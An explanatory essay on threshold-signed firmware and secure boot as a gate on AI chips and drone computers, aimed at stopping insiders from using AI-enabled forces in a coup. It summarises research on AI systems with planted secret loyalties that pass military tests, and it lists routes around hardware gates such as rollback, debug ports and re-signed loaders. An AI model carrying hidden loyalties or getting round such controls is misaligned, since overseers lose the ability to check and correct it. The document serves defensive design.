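# Threshold-Signed Firmware and Secure Boot as a Gate on AI Hardware

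## Why control what the hardware runs instead of who holds the weights

Secure boot is a start-up process that lets a computer chip run only software with a valid digital signature. It is an ordinary technology. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of the iPhone, where a security module allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. Usually one company holds the signing key. Threshold signing divides that power among several independent signers, so that a valid signature requires a minimum number of them to cooperate, say five out of nine. An AI chip that required such a signature would run new code only after five of the nine had approved it, so no general, minister or chief executive could authorise new code alone.

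The main alternative is to keep the AI model itself encrypted and split the key among several holders. Which approach protects better depends on the threat, which is fairly specific where armed force is concerned.

### Force without human refusal

On 3 December 2024 Yoon Suk Yeol, then president of South Korea, declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament, as I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* recounts. The troops hesitated when angry, unarmed citizens blocked their way. According to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*, the delay gave lawmakers time to gather, and martial law ended after six hours at the National Assembly's request. The plan failed both because the soldiers hesitated and because the constitution let the Assembly vote martial law down. A court has since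 sentenced Yoon to life in prison for rebellion, as reported in Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

Soldiers are not a dependable check on coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some took very few people, such as the 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and the ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this with a theory from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Nobody in an army wants to fight fellow soldiers, so everyone tries to end up on the winning side. The plotter's main task is to convince the other soldiers that the outcome is already settled, so even a coup started by a few people depends on persuading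 others.

Illegitimate power grabs have traditionally required "many hands", and AI could do the work of those hands, according to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a drone operator, who can control only one drone and may refuse an unethical order. AI removes both limits. Existing rules may not prevent this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises United States policy as requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, a requirement that one commander acting alone could satisfy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said his main concern about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", The Decoder reported in January 2026.

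Davidson and his co-authors describe four ways to seize power with military AI. A head of state or commander could get the armed forces to deploy systems that obey one person, perhaps during a crisis, when there is less scrutiny. A company executive or an official could plant a secret loyalty in systems that then pass the military's tests. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over many weapons at once, particularly if the weapons share software. Or a small group could build its own army in secret, using AI to design it and robots to manufacture it. The co-authors propose rules for legitimate use, technical measures to enforce them, and spreading power and information among several institutions. For weapons, the rules include training systems to refuse illegal orders, buying from several independent suppliers, and making sure that no one person commands enough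 machines for a coup. Orders would either pass through human subordinates or, for a large group of machines, need approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto them. Davidson and his co-authors also want a hard-coded off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgment. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but think that many would-be plotters may be opportunists who act only if they get an easy chance.

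Most of the rules for weapons would exist as software. A requirement for three approvals is a few lines of code on the weapon's computer, and a trained disposition to refuse illegal orders is stored in the model's weights. Anyone who can load different code or a different model can remove either one, so the rules depend on controlling what the machine runs.

### Chips, keys and signatures

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. A small image-recognition model may have a few million weights and a large language model hundreds of billions. The file can be copied like any other, and anyone with a copy, a suitable computer and fairly standard software can run the model without asking its developer.

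For the largest models, a suitable computer has many accelerators, chips designed for the large amount of arithmetic that AI requires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) illustrates their scale with Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. A drone, missile or robot carries a much smaller weapon computer, the onboard processor that runs its navigation, recognition or targeting software. This processor may have to work without any communications link.

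Accelerators and weapon computers both depend on firmware, the low-level software that a chip runs first and that controls the rest of the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that several components of an accelerator typically have their own firmware, and that firmware has a security advantage over other software. Ordinary programs are easy to modify or replace, whereas a device with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

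Signing relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The common function SHA-256, for example, always gives 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrecognisably different string, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. Davidson and colleagues suggest hashing a model's weights straight after training and storing the result in several safe places, so that later checks would expose tampering. A hash alone shows whether a file has changed, but not who approved it.

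A digital signature records approval of a file. The signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file *m*, the signer computes its hash *h* = H(*m*) and uses the private key to calculate a signature *s* from *h*. A chip that receives *m* and *s* recomputes the hash and checks *s* against it using the public key. The check succeeds only if the holder of the matching private key produced *s* for that hash. If somebody alters the file, the hash changes and the check fails.

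In Petrie's design for an off-switch inside accelerators, the manufacturer wires the public key permanently into the circuit. The chip never needs the private key, which stays elsewhere, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to extract. This assumes that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Petrie sees a real possibility that this assumption will fail, for instance because of quantum computers, and proposes using several different algorithms on one chip.

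Signing a file does not stop anyone from reading it. Encryption makes a file unreadable without a key, but does not by itself show that anyone approved the contents.

### Two places to put the lock

Weight encryption keeps the weights encrypted and makes the key available only when a quorum agrees, meaning any *k* of *n* named people or offices. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes a version that works between chips, in which weights leave a protected chip only in encrypted form, possibly such that only certain other protected chips can decrypt them. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it without the key, whatever computers the thief owns. However, a chip must decrypt the weights to use them.

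With a hardware gate, the weights could in principle be public, because the chip will run only code, or work only under licences, that a quorum has signed. Today the approver is typically the chip vendor, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that it may be feasible to transfer this authority to somebody else by revoking the vendor's key. A licence lets a chip do a limited amount of work before it needs another. For licences, *Resourced Authority* (2026) places governing authority in the signing key and lists a threshold of representatives among its possible holders. Giving the key to a quorum is therefore both a security measure and a decision about who governs the machines.

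If secrecy is the only protection, one leaked copy of the decrypted weights defeats it permanently. That copy is easy to duplicate and runs on any suitable computer, so the quorum can no longer prevent misuse by refusing requests. A gate on the hardware still works after the weights leak, except on machines that never had it or where somebody has broken it. An attacker who defeats the gate on one drone by tampering with its circuits must start again on the next.

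A stolen signing key, or a flaw shared by every chip of a given type, can still open many machines at once. To limit the risk from key theft, Petrie proposes a quorum, so that no single holder's key is enough, and separate keys for separate batches of chips, so that one theft opens only one batch. Unlike encryption, a gate does nothing about chips that can run the same model without enforcing the quorum's signature. If such chips are cheap and plentiful, an encrypted file that has not leaked is the better protection. The two methods can be combined, and the flexible-guarantee proposal includes both. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) favours governing AI through hardware but still treats hardware as one layer among several.

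### Three tests and three adversaries

One way to compare the designs is to ask what each still prevents after an adversary has found a particular way around it.

- Theft: somebody obtains the weights or other software without permission. Can they put it to use?
- Rebuilding: somebody trains a similar model, or writes conventional targeting software that does the job well enough. Nothing has leaked, so does the safeguard still bind them?
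- Replacing the hardware: somebody leaves the gated machines alone and runs the software on ungated ones. How good do those have to be, and how hard are they to get?

The answers depend on who the attacker is. An outside thief has neither the machines nor permission to use them. Petrie's main attacker is of this kind, a secret project with around a billion dollars and real hardware expertise but no state backing. A state can order chips without a gate or build its own. In Petrie's more ambitious threat model, the attacker is a nation-state that holds the chips, openly tries to unlock them, and may have helped design or manufacture them.

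An insider with lawful custody of the weights, such as a general, a defence minister, a head of state, or an executive of the company that operates the machines, does not need to steal anything. Davidson and colleagues, writing about AI companies, call insiders the most significant threat, especially senior executives who have the necessary permissions or can demand them. They ask for security that holds against even the most senior insiders. The same reasoning applies to an army, which runs on superiors giving orders to subordinates.

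Suppose an air force has a thousand armed drones, and their approved software requires three officers from separate commands to authorise any strike inside the country. A general who controls the bases wants to remove that rule. Encrypting the recognition model's weights would hardly slow the general down, because the quorum released the key when the drones entered service, and requiring a new release at every start-up would be awkward for a weapon that must work out of contact. Encryption also doesn't stop the general's technicians from loading an altered control program or a different model. A gate that runs only signed software does stop them, as long as it works, because the altered program lacks the quorum's signature. The general would then need the cooperation of *k* separate signers, rather than just the one company that holds an ordinary manufacturer's key. This restores some of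 the old need for many cooperating people.

The gate does not help if the software the signers approved already obeys the general. It also does not stop a patient insider who controls procurement as well and can buy ungated replacements. Such an insider is effectively the state adversary. Buying replacements takes time and suppliers, whereas Yoon's attempt was over in six hours. This route is closer to the secret build-out that Davidson and colleagues describe.

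Custody also gives the insider the best conditions for breaking the gate. CNAS warns that commercial hardware protections are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who physically holds the device. The gate also has little margin for failure, because a coup can succeed with a small force. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, which is reasonable for data centres, where a handful of unlocked accelerators achieve little. The coup in Ghana took ten soldiers. In the AXRP interview, Davidson thinks a secretly loyal tenth of an automated force would be enough if the rest stood idle. In the example, that tenth is a hundred drones, which the general already has in his hangars.

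## How secure boot makes a chip refuse unapproved code

Even with secure boot, the general's technicians can write whatever they like into a drone's storage, often a flash memory chip soldered beside the processor. But each time the processor powers on, secure boot makes it check what is in storage before executing any of it. The Open Compute Project's *Hardware Secure Boot* is a detailed public specification of this process that engineers from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Intel and other companies wrote for the devices inside cloud servers.

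### One start-up, step by step

When a chip with secure boot powers on, its processor first runs code from a ROM, a small memory whose contents nobody can change after manufacture. The chip also has one-time fuses, tiny elements that an electric current switches permanently from 0 to 1. Before the product ships, its maker burns the hash of a public key into these fuses. The ROM code and the fused hash together form the root of trust, on which every later check depends.

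Storing a hash instead of the key saves fuses. The specification calls for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, while a SHA-384 hash is only 384 bits. The full key can be kept in ordinary storage next to the firmware, because a substituted key's hash would not match the one in the fuses.

A start-up then goes as follows.

1. The processor executes the ROM code.
2. The ROM code copies the public key, the first piece of replaceable firmware (usually a small loader) and the loader's signature from storage into memory inside the chip.
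3. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses. If they differ, it rejects the key.
4. If they match, it hashes the loader and uses the key to check the loader's signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the processor starts the loader. If not, the loader never runs, and the ROM code tries another storage device or a recovery routine.
6. The loader checks the next piece of software in the same way before starting it, and so on up the chain.

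Let *F* be the fused value, *pk* the public key, *m*₁ the loader and *s*₁ its signature. The chip runs *m*₁ only if H(*pk*) = *F* and *s*₁ is a valid signature on *m*₁ under *pk*. Each later stage *m*ᵢ₊₁ runs only if stage *m*ᵢ has checked it. So every stage in the chain is approved, as long as each one checks the next and has no flaw that lets an attacker divert its execution.

The protection stops at the first stage that loads code without checking it. If a drone's operating system starts any control program it finds in storage, technicians can replace that program without changing the firmware. A gate on weapons therefore has to extend the chain of checks at least as far as the control program.

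The copying in step 2 prevents an attacker from swapping the loader after it is checked. If the ROM code checked the loader in external storage and then ran it from there, an attacker with a device on the connecting wires could supply the approved loader for the check and a different one to run. The specification also forbids checks that rely on a secret inside the chip and calls for protection against glitching, such as a voltage dip timed to make the processor skip a comparison.

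A failed check doesn't have to disable a machine permanently. The Open Compute Project requires that devices remain recoverable, but every recovery path must also check signatures. A drone with altered software could fall back to an approved copy if it has one stored.

In many designs, the root key signs only a short list of other keys, and those keys sign the firmware. The company can then keep the root private key offline and use the others for routine work. But if a quorum of signers controls only the root key, anyone who holds one of the firmware-signing keys can still approve firmware alone.

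### Old versions, stolen keys and debug ports

An ordinary firmware signature does not expire. If version 6 of the drone software let one officer order a strike and version 7 required three, the general could reload version 6 because its signature would still be valid.

Rollback protection closes this route. Each release has a version number *v* inside its signed portion, and the chip keeps a counter *c* in fuses or other protected memory. The chip runs the release only if *v* ≥ *c*. After a successful update, *c* rises to the new version number, and it can never fall. A device may need several counters, one for each piece of firmware that its maker updates separately. Some accelerators already in use have a similar restriction. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers using its Secure AI features that they cannot expect to return from version 1.8.0 of its HGX Hopper firmware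 to 1.7.1 or earlier.

The counter protects a machine only if somebody has raised it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, points out that if one signed release has a flaw, chips last updated before that release can keep accepting it indefinitely. An owner who wants to get around the gate would therefore decline the next update. Petrie proposes making owners prove that the counter has increased. This works on a company that needs a regulator's goodwill, but it is less useful against a commander who has stopped responding.

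A counter also doesn't help after a signing key is stolen, because the thief can give malicious firmware any version number. Key revocation deals with this by burning a fuse that marks the key as invalid. This takes very little space, since one byte of fuses can cancel eight keys. The specification allows a device to cancel a key only while another valid key remains, so the last key is permanent. It also requires the instruction to arrive in firmware that the device has authenticated, because otherwise a software flaw could let an attacker cancel the owner's key, install another and take over the device. Like a raised counter, a revocation affects only the machines that load it, so drones that never receive the update continue to accept the stolen key.

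Debug ports can give an attacker more direct access to the chip. Engineers test electronic components through a connection called JTAG, which on many processors lets them halt execution and change memory. On a finished product, an attacker could use such a port to alter code after it had passed the signature check, so manufacturers usually lock the port, often with fuses. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that JTAG is off on NVIDIA's recent accelerators in confidential mode, a setting that shields a customer's data from the data centre's operator. The hardware also blocks changes to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

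### Refusing, recording and reporting

Secure boot is easy to confuse with measured boot and attestation because people often discuss them together. The Open Compute Project avoids the terms "trusted boot" and "verified boot" because they mean different things to different readers.

In measured boot, the chip hashes each piece of code as it loads and adds the hash to a protected record. A common method keeps a running value *R* and replaces it with H(*R* ‖ H(*m*)) whenever code *m* loads, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Code that loads later can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value, so a malicious program can't erase the trace of its own loading, but measured boot doesn't stop it from running.

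Attestation reports the record to somebody else. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how this works on the H100. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. At start-up, the chip combines that secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A verifier program confirms that the signature leads back to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

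An attestation report restrains a machine only if whoever receives it controls something the machine needs. A group holding the key to encrypted weights could refuse to release it to a chip with the wrong firmware. But a drone that already has its weights on board can fly even if its report is rejected. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks customers' programs until attestation succeeds, but the customer runs the verifier and decides whether to proceed. This protects the customer from a dishonest data centre but does little to restrain the customer.

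Of the three, only secure boot can itself block unapproved code. Attestation is still useful alongside it because it can show the signers which version a distant chip is running and, if the designers include it, the value of the rollback counter.

### What NVIDIA's accelerators check

Accelerators gained these protections over several generations. NVIDIA dates firmware authentication to its Volta chips, which used AES, a cipher that uses the same secret key to make and check the authentication mark. Turing and Ampere chips added firmware revocation and defences against glitching. Hopper, the H100's generation, added measured boot and a root of trust on the processor die.

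The H100 can also have a root of trust outside its main processor, the graphics processing unit (GPU). According to NVIDIA's product brief for one version of the card, which Petrie quotes, a separate device called the CEC authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU may boot from it. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation among the CEC's functions. Gu and colleagues identify the CEC as a Microchip controller, the CEC1736, and report that both it and the boot ROM of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP) authenticate the FSP's firmware before the FSP finishes starting.

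The next steps are visible from outside because they involve software on the host computer. The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes them for Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. The driver waits for the FSP to complete its own secure boot, then sends it a message containing the location of a firmware image in the host's memory, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The FSP verifies the image and starts it, and that image verifies and starts the larger program that manages the GPU. On Ampere chips, the driver had to coordinate a longer series of stages.

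These later firmware images come with NVIDIA's driver, so they sit in memory that the machine's owner controls. The owner can edit them, but the GPU will not run the edited version. A hardware gate needs this property, and NVIDIA's data-centre chips already have it.

According to the same documentation, software can change certain settings through the FSP without a firmware update. These include confidential mode, memory error correction and the configuration of the links between GPUs. Approving the firmware therefore does not lock these settings. If a quorum wanted to enforce a rule that was a setting of this kind, the setting would need separate protection.

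Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's newest platform, Vera Rubin, has entered production with hardware-level attestation in its rack-scale system. A rack contains 72 GPUs, other processors and switches, each of which can run its own firmware. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA said that one of the new challenges is attesting all of these devices as a single trusted system. A gate on such a rack has a similar problem, since an attacker might use an unchecked switch or host processor to interfere with the checked GPUs.

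Outsiders cannot fully examine this boot process. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the H100's design from driver code, patents and intercepted messages. They took the overall boot order from an NVIDIA engineer's post on a developer forum. An NVIDIA talk assigned attestation to the FSP, but the company's patents assign it to a different processor on the chip. Petrie could not establish how much protected memory the H100 has left for new uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists well-vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, and their adoption in leading AI chips, as open research tasks. Until such designs are adopted, signers from outside NVIDIA would be approving firmware without being able to fully inspect the process that checks it.

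### Open designs and customers' keys

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip, so anyone can read how its ROM decides whether to run firmware. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, each firmware image carries a public key. An attacker can sign an image with their own key and attach that key, so the ROM code accepts only keys that also appear in the chip's one-time memory. Which of those keys work depends on the chip's life stage. Test keys work during manufacturing tests and, if the one-time memory permits, on chips returned for repair. Development keys work only on development chips, and a chip in its production state accepts neither kind.

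OpenTitan's hash can also tie a signature to particular hardware. The ROM code computes

*h* = SHA-256(*u* ‖ *m*),

where *m* is the rest of the image and *u* is a set of usage constraints, which can include the chip's identity number and its life-cycle state. The ROM code takes *u* from the hardware instead of relying on the values written in the image. If the signer computed *h* for chip 417, the signature fails on chip 418. With a feature like this, a quorum could approve new software for twenty named drones without approving it for the other 980.

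Some processors let the customer add a key. Cloudflare's *Armed to Boot* (2023) describes how the company did this with server processors from Ampere Computing (unrelated to NVIDIA's Ampere generation). Cloudflare gave Ampere the hash of its public key and its choice of debug settings. Ampere then built a special firmware image that runs once, during the server's manufacture, and burns both into the processor's fuses. When Cloudflare later loaded an unsigned version of the firmware that starts the operating system, the server failed to boot.

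However, the processor first uses Ampere's key to authenticate the early firmware, which then performs the check against Cloudflare's key. In principle, Ampere could sign early firmware that skips that check. A quorum that controlled only a later link in the chain would also have to trust the manufacturer not to do this. Cloudflare's protection also did not yet cover the server's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use for remote access.

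NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers that companies build into robots and drones, also rely on the customer to supply the key. The company making the finished product burns the hash of its own key into the module's fuses, along with the settings that make the check compulsory. Until then, the module will run unsigned boot software. A data sheet that lists secure boot therefore shows only that a weapon computer could have a gate. An inspection of the fuses or an attestation report is needed to establish whether a given machine has one.

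### Spacecraft and weapons

Much less information is public about military hardware. Spacecraft are a partial exception because of SPARTA, a public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, published by the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programmes. Under its model requirements for secure boot, the boot firmware must check the boot loader, the boot configuration file and the operating system, in that order. If a check fails, the spacecraft must enter a recovery routine and must not execute the rejected data. It must also perform attestation at each stage of start-up. Checking the configuration file is useful because an attacker can sometimes do a lot by changing settings alone.

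SPARTA's root of trust is a public key that can be loaded only once, after purchase, so the buyer chooses the key and no one can replace it later. But the buyer also has no obvious remedy if the matching private key leaks, which is why the Open Compute Project recommends leaving room for more than one root key. A satellite operator may reasonably accept that risk, but an army with thousands of drones and a changing list of signers probably should not.

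These are template requirements, with blanks for the organisation's name, so they are evidence of what specialists recommend but not of what any particular satellite contains.

The relevant policy for US weapons is anti-tamper, meaning engineering that makes it harder for somebody holding a weapon to extract or alter its critical technology. The Department of the Air Force's *Systems Security Engineering Cyber Guidebook* (2021) lists anti-tamper with cybersecurity, software assurance and supply-chain control as disciplines that weapon programmes have to build into their engineering. The specific measures in individual weapons are mostly secret because publishing them would help an enemy, so outsiders generally can't find out which weapon computers enforce secure boot, who holds the keys, or whether the armed service that owns a weapon can replace them.

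Anti-tamper protection is also mainly meant to stop a different adversary, a foreign power that captures or buys the weapon. A missile could resist every attempt by its captors to load new code and still accept anything signed by the service that fired it. Physical protection of this kind is necessary against the general in the drone example, but it is not enough, because the outcome also depends on who can produce a valid signature.

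### The usual signer

In most cases one organisation, normally the manufacturer, can sign firmware alone. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Where customers have their own keys, as with Jetson, the customer usually becomes the single signer instead.

The Open Compute Project tries to limit the manufacturer's control. Its specification requires that secure boot allow complete transfer of a device to a new owner, and that manufacturers not keep master unlock keys or backdoor keys. It also provides for devices that require a two-out-of-two quorum of signatures, one from the manufacturer and one from the customer. The chip must enforce both equally, and neither signature can override the other.

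Relying on a single signer is risky even if nobody steals the key. Petrie also warns that an attacker could get one of the manufacturer's employees to introduce a backdoor or produce a modified version of the firmware. A head of state might not need to steal the key or recruit an employee if the manufacturer is a domestic company that will sign what the government orders it to sign. Requiring several people to sign would not complicate the chip's check, which uses the same arithmetic whether one person or five had to cooperate to make the signature.

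## Requiring several signers before code will run

Suppose the air force in the drone example wants five of nine named signers to approve each new version of the control program. It could do this with an office rule, a threshold signature or a multisignature list.

An office rule uses one private key, usually kept inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without releasing the key. A written procedure, or a setting in the module, requires five people to approve each signature. The drone receives one ordinary signature. Anyone who steals the key, or who administers the module and can change the setting, can sign code without the approvals, and the drone will still run it.

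With a threshold signature, nine people each hold a share of the key, and any five can produce a signature together without assembling the whole key in one place. The drone again checks one ordinary signature against one public key, but a thief now has to obtain five shares.

In a multisignature list, each of the nine signers has a complete key pair. The file carries five separate signatures, and the chip's boot code checks each one against a different public key and counts the valid ones. This takes more storage, and the boot code has to include the counting logic.

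| | Office rule | Threshold signature | Multisignature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip checks | One signature, one public key | One signature, one public key | Five signatures, five different public keys |
| Where a key that can approve code alone exists | In the signing device | Nowhere, if the signers created and kept their shares properly | Nowhere |
| Evidence of who signed | The office's own records | The signers' own records | The signatures in the file |
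| Replacing a signer | Change the procedure | Issue new shares | Get the chip to accept a new list |

Only the multisignature list lets the chip itself confirm that several parties signed. In the other two arrangements, the chip confirms that somebody used the key, and outsiders have to trust the signing organisation's account of how many people that took. Even with the list, the chip counts keys rather than people, so the drone can't detect whether one officer holds five of the nine keys.

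### A two-of-three signature by hand

Schnorr signatures are easy for several signers to produce jointly because signing requires only simple arithmetic on the private key. The example below has three signers, any two of whom can sign. Its numbers are tiny, so anyone could break it in seconds. Real systems use numbers of around 256 bits.

The public calculations are modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, because 2¹¹ = 2048 = 89 × 23 + 1, and exponents therefore matter only modulo 11. The private key is 7, and the public key is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

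To split the key, 7, a dealer chooses a straight line whose value at zero is the key, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11. The three shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Two points determine a line, so any two shares determine the key. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because for each of the 11 possible keys, a line with that value at zero passes through the share. A five-of-nine scheme uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

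Signers 1 and 2 can find the line's value at zero from 2 × f(1) − f(2). Since −1 is the same as 10 modulo 11, their coefficients are 2 and 10, and 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. But they must not compute this sum, because whoever did would have the whole key. They sign as follows instead.

1. Each signer picks a nonce, a secret random number for use in one signature only. Signer 1 picks 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16. Signer 2 picks 9 and publishes 2⁹ = 512, which is 6 modulo 23.
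2. They multiply the published values to get R = 16 × 6 = 96, which is 4 modulo 23.
3. They compute a challenge by hashing R, the public key and the firmware together. Say that it comes to 5.
4. Each signer computes a partial answer, which is the nonce plus the challenge times the coefficient times the share, modulo 11. Signer 1 gets 4 + 5 × 2 × 10 = 104, which is 5. Signer 2 gets 9 + 5 × 10 × 2 = 109, which is 10.
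5. The partial answers add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11. The signature consists of R = 4 and this sum, z = 4.

The chip recomputes the challenge from the firmware it has received and checks whether 2ᶻ equals R times the public key raised to the challenge, modulo 23. Here 2⁴ and 4 × 13⁵ both equal 16 modulo 23, so the chip accepts the firmware.

Now suppose one person holds the entire key, 7, and happens to choose the nonce 2. Then R = 2² = 4, the challenge is again 5, and z = 2 + 5 × 7 = 37, which is 4 modulo 11. The signature is identical to the one two people made together, so neither a chip nor anyone else can tell from a threshold signature that more than one person took part.

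### What FROST adds

The procedure above would be unsafe even with large numbers. FROST is a version designed for real use. The Internet Research Task Force published its specification in 2024 as RFC 9591.

In the simple procedure, signer 2 can wait for signer 1's published value before choosing a nonce, and so influence R and the challenge. This gains little in a single signing session. But if many sessions are open at once, a dishonest signer can choose values so that the honest signers' partial answers combine into a valid signature on a file they never approved.

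In FROST, each signer first publishes values for two nonces, *d* and *e*. Its partial answer then uses the nonce *d* + ρ*e*, where ρ is a hash of the signer's number, the group's public key, the message and everybody's published values. If the dishonest signer changes any of these, ρ changes for every signer, which breaks the relationships between sessions that the attack needs.

Signers also need a fresh nonce for every signature. If signer 1 used the nonce 4 again on a file whose challenge was 6, the partial answer would be 4 + 6 × 2 × 10 = 124, or 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the earlier answer, 5, gives −2, or 9, which is twice the share modulo 11. Anyone who saw both partial answers could therefore work out that the share is 10. The RFC mixes the secret share into the generation of each nonce, so that a poor random number generator alone is less likely to cause a repeat.

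FROST also lets the group check each partial signature and identify a signer who sends a bad one. It doesn't guarantee that a signing attempt will finish. If one of five participants drops out halfway, the group has to start again with somebody else. The RFC describes a dealer who creates the key shares and so knows the whole key at first, though other protocols let the signers generate shares without one.

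When the group uses Ed25519, a common Schnorr-type scheme, the result passes the same check as a signature from one person. Threshold methods also exist for RSA, which NVIDIA's boot process uses, and for ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme whose signing formula is harder to divide among signers. NVIDIA could in principle split an existing RSA key among several institutions without altering the chips it has sold. But the company has held the whole key, so outsiders would have to trust that it had destroyed every copy of it.

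### Boot systems that count signatures

Some existing products and software use multisignature lists. One example is the Trezor One, a hardware wallet, which is a small device that holds the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. Trezor's published format for the firmware file starts with a header that has room for three signatures, each with a number identifying the public key that should verify it. The bootloader, the program that checks and starts the firmware, verifies all three signatures and requires the key numbers to be distinct.

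Without the rule about distinct keys, one signer could fill all three slots. Checking for duplicate signatures wouldn't catch this, because one ECDSA key can produce many valid signatures on the same file. In the current format, the signatures cover the header's version number and the hashes of the code, so the signers approve a particular version and nobody can relabel it afterwards. The older format left the header unsigned.

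Trezor's firmware check protects a wallet's owner from somebody else's code. According to Trezor, the device displays a warning if the bootloader finds unofficial firmware, which is reasonable for that purpose. A warning would not be enough for a hardware gate, which has a different purpose, because the general in the drone example would ignore it.

System Transparency, an open-source project, has a bootloader called stboot that can download an operating system, verify its signatures and start it. Its trust policy includes a field called `ospkg_signature_threshold`, according to pkg.go.dev's *trust* (2025), a page of Go documentation. An administrator who wants to require three signatures sets this field to three. In the project's example, stboot can't read the policy because the file is missing, so it attempts to reboot.

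The boot-transparency library can require more. The sample policy in pkg.go.dev's *boot-transparency* (2026) names two signers, sets a quorum of two, and requires a minimum version of the Linux kernel, compiled with one particular security option. The signers' claims about the software must appear in a transparency log, a public record designed so that nobody can quietly remove or alter entries. A bootloader can check the proof that they were logged without a network connection, which would suit a drone. Even a full quorum couldn't then approve code in secret, provided that somebody outside the quorum watches the log. The library is unfinished, and its developers warn that some of the code does not work.

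### Where the count has to happen

stboot reads the required number of signatures from a file. It typically runs from an initramfs, a small bundle of files that Linux loads into memory early in start-up. Someone who can replace that bundle can lower the requirement, for example from three signatures to one, or substitute a bootloader that doesn't count signatures. The requirement therefore holds only if an earlier stage checks the bundle, and only against people who can't get that stage to accept a different one.

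A quorum checked in replaceable firmware is only as strong as the key that signs that firmware. Suppose the manufacturer alone signs a drone's loader, three officers must sign its operating system, and five must sign its control program. The manufacturer, like Ampere with Cloudflare's servers, can sign a new loader that skips every later check, and the drone will then run anything. If *qᵢ* is the number of independent signers who must cooperate to replace stage *i*, a plotter needs only as many signers as the smallest *qᵢ* in the chain up to and including the control program, which is one for this drone.

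On all five Trezor wallet models that the company describes, the bootloader that checks the firmware signatures can itself be updated. On the newer models, an unchangeable program called the boardloader checks the bootloader first. Fewer than three signers could bypass a three-signature requirement on the firmware unless replacing the bootloader also takes at least three. OpenTitan has a similar hierarchy, which reserves certain stages for the organisation that created the chip, so the device's owner cannot change them. Buyers therefore don't have to trust previous owners, but any quorum of owners has less authority than the chip's creator.

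The most direct remedy is to check the number of signatures in ROM, so that even the first replaceable stage needs five. This adds code that nobody can repair, so a mistake in the counting, such as forgetting to require distinct keys, would last as long as the chip. OpenTitan's designers keep their ROM as simple as possible for this reason.

The other option is to leave the ROM unchanged and make the fused public key a threshold key. Enough signers must then use their shares to produce a single signature, which the ROM code checks as before. This is easier to build, but the chip can't verify for itself that several parties signed. The scheme is also no more secure than the ceremony in which the signers created their shares.

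A sensible compromise would combine the two. The ROM could require a signature from each of three institutions, a modest extension of the two-signature arrangement in the Open Compute Project's specification. Each institution could then split its key among several staff so that no single employee could use it. Whichever design the air force chose, it would have to apply the same requirement to recovery images, debug unlocking and every other way to load new code.

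### Who may change the quorum

Signers retire, die and lose their keys, so long-lived machines need a way to replace them. That procedure is another way to bypass the quorum. If the manufacturer can sign a new list of public keys, it can appoint nine of its own employees as signers. If any five existing signers can approve a new list, they can remove the other four and, unless the ROM fixes a minimum, lower the number of required signatures from five to one.

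A designer could require more signatures, say seven of nine, to change the list of signers than to approve an ordinary release. Three signers could then block the removal of a colleague whom the general had bribed. Any choice of *k* and *n* involves the same trade-off between captured and unavailable signers. The chip's rollback counter must also cover the list, or someone could reload an old version and reinstate dismissed signers.

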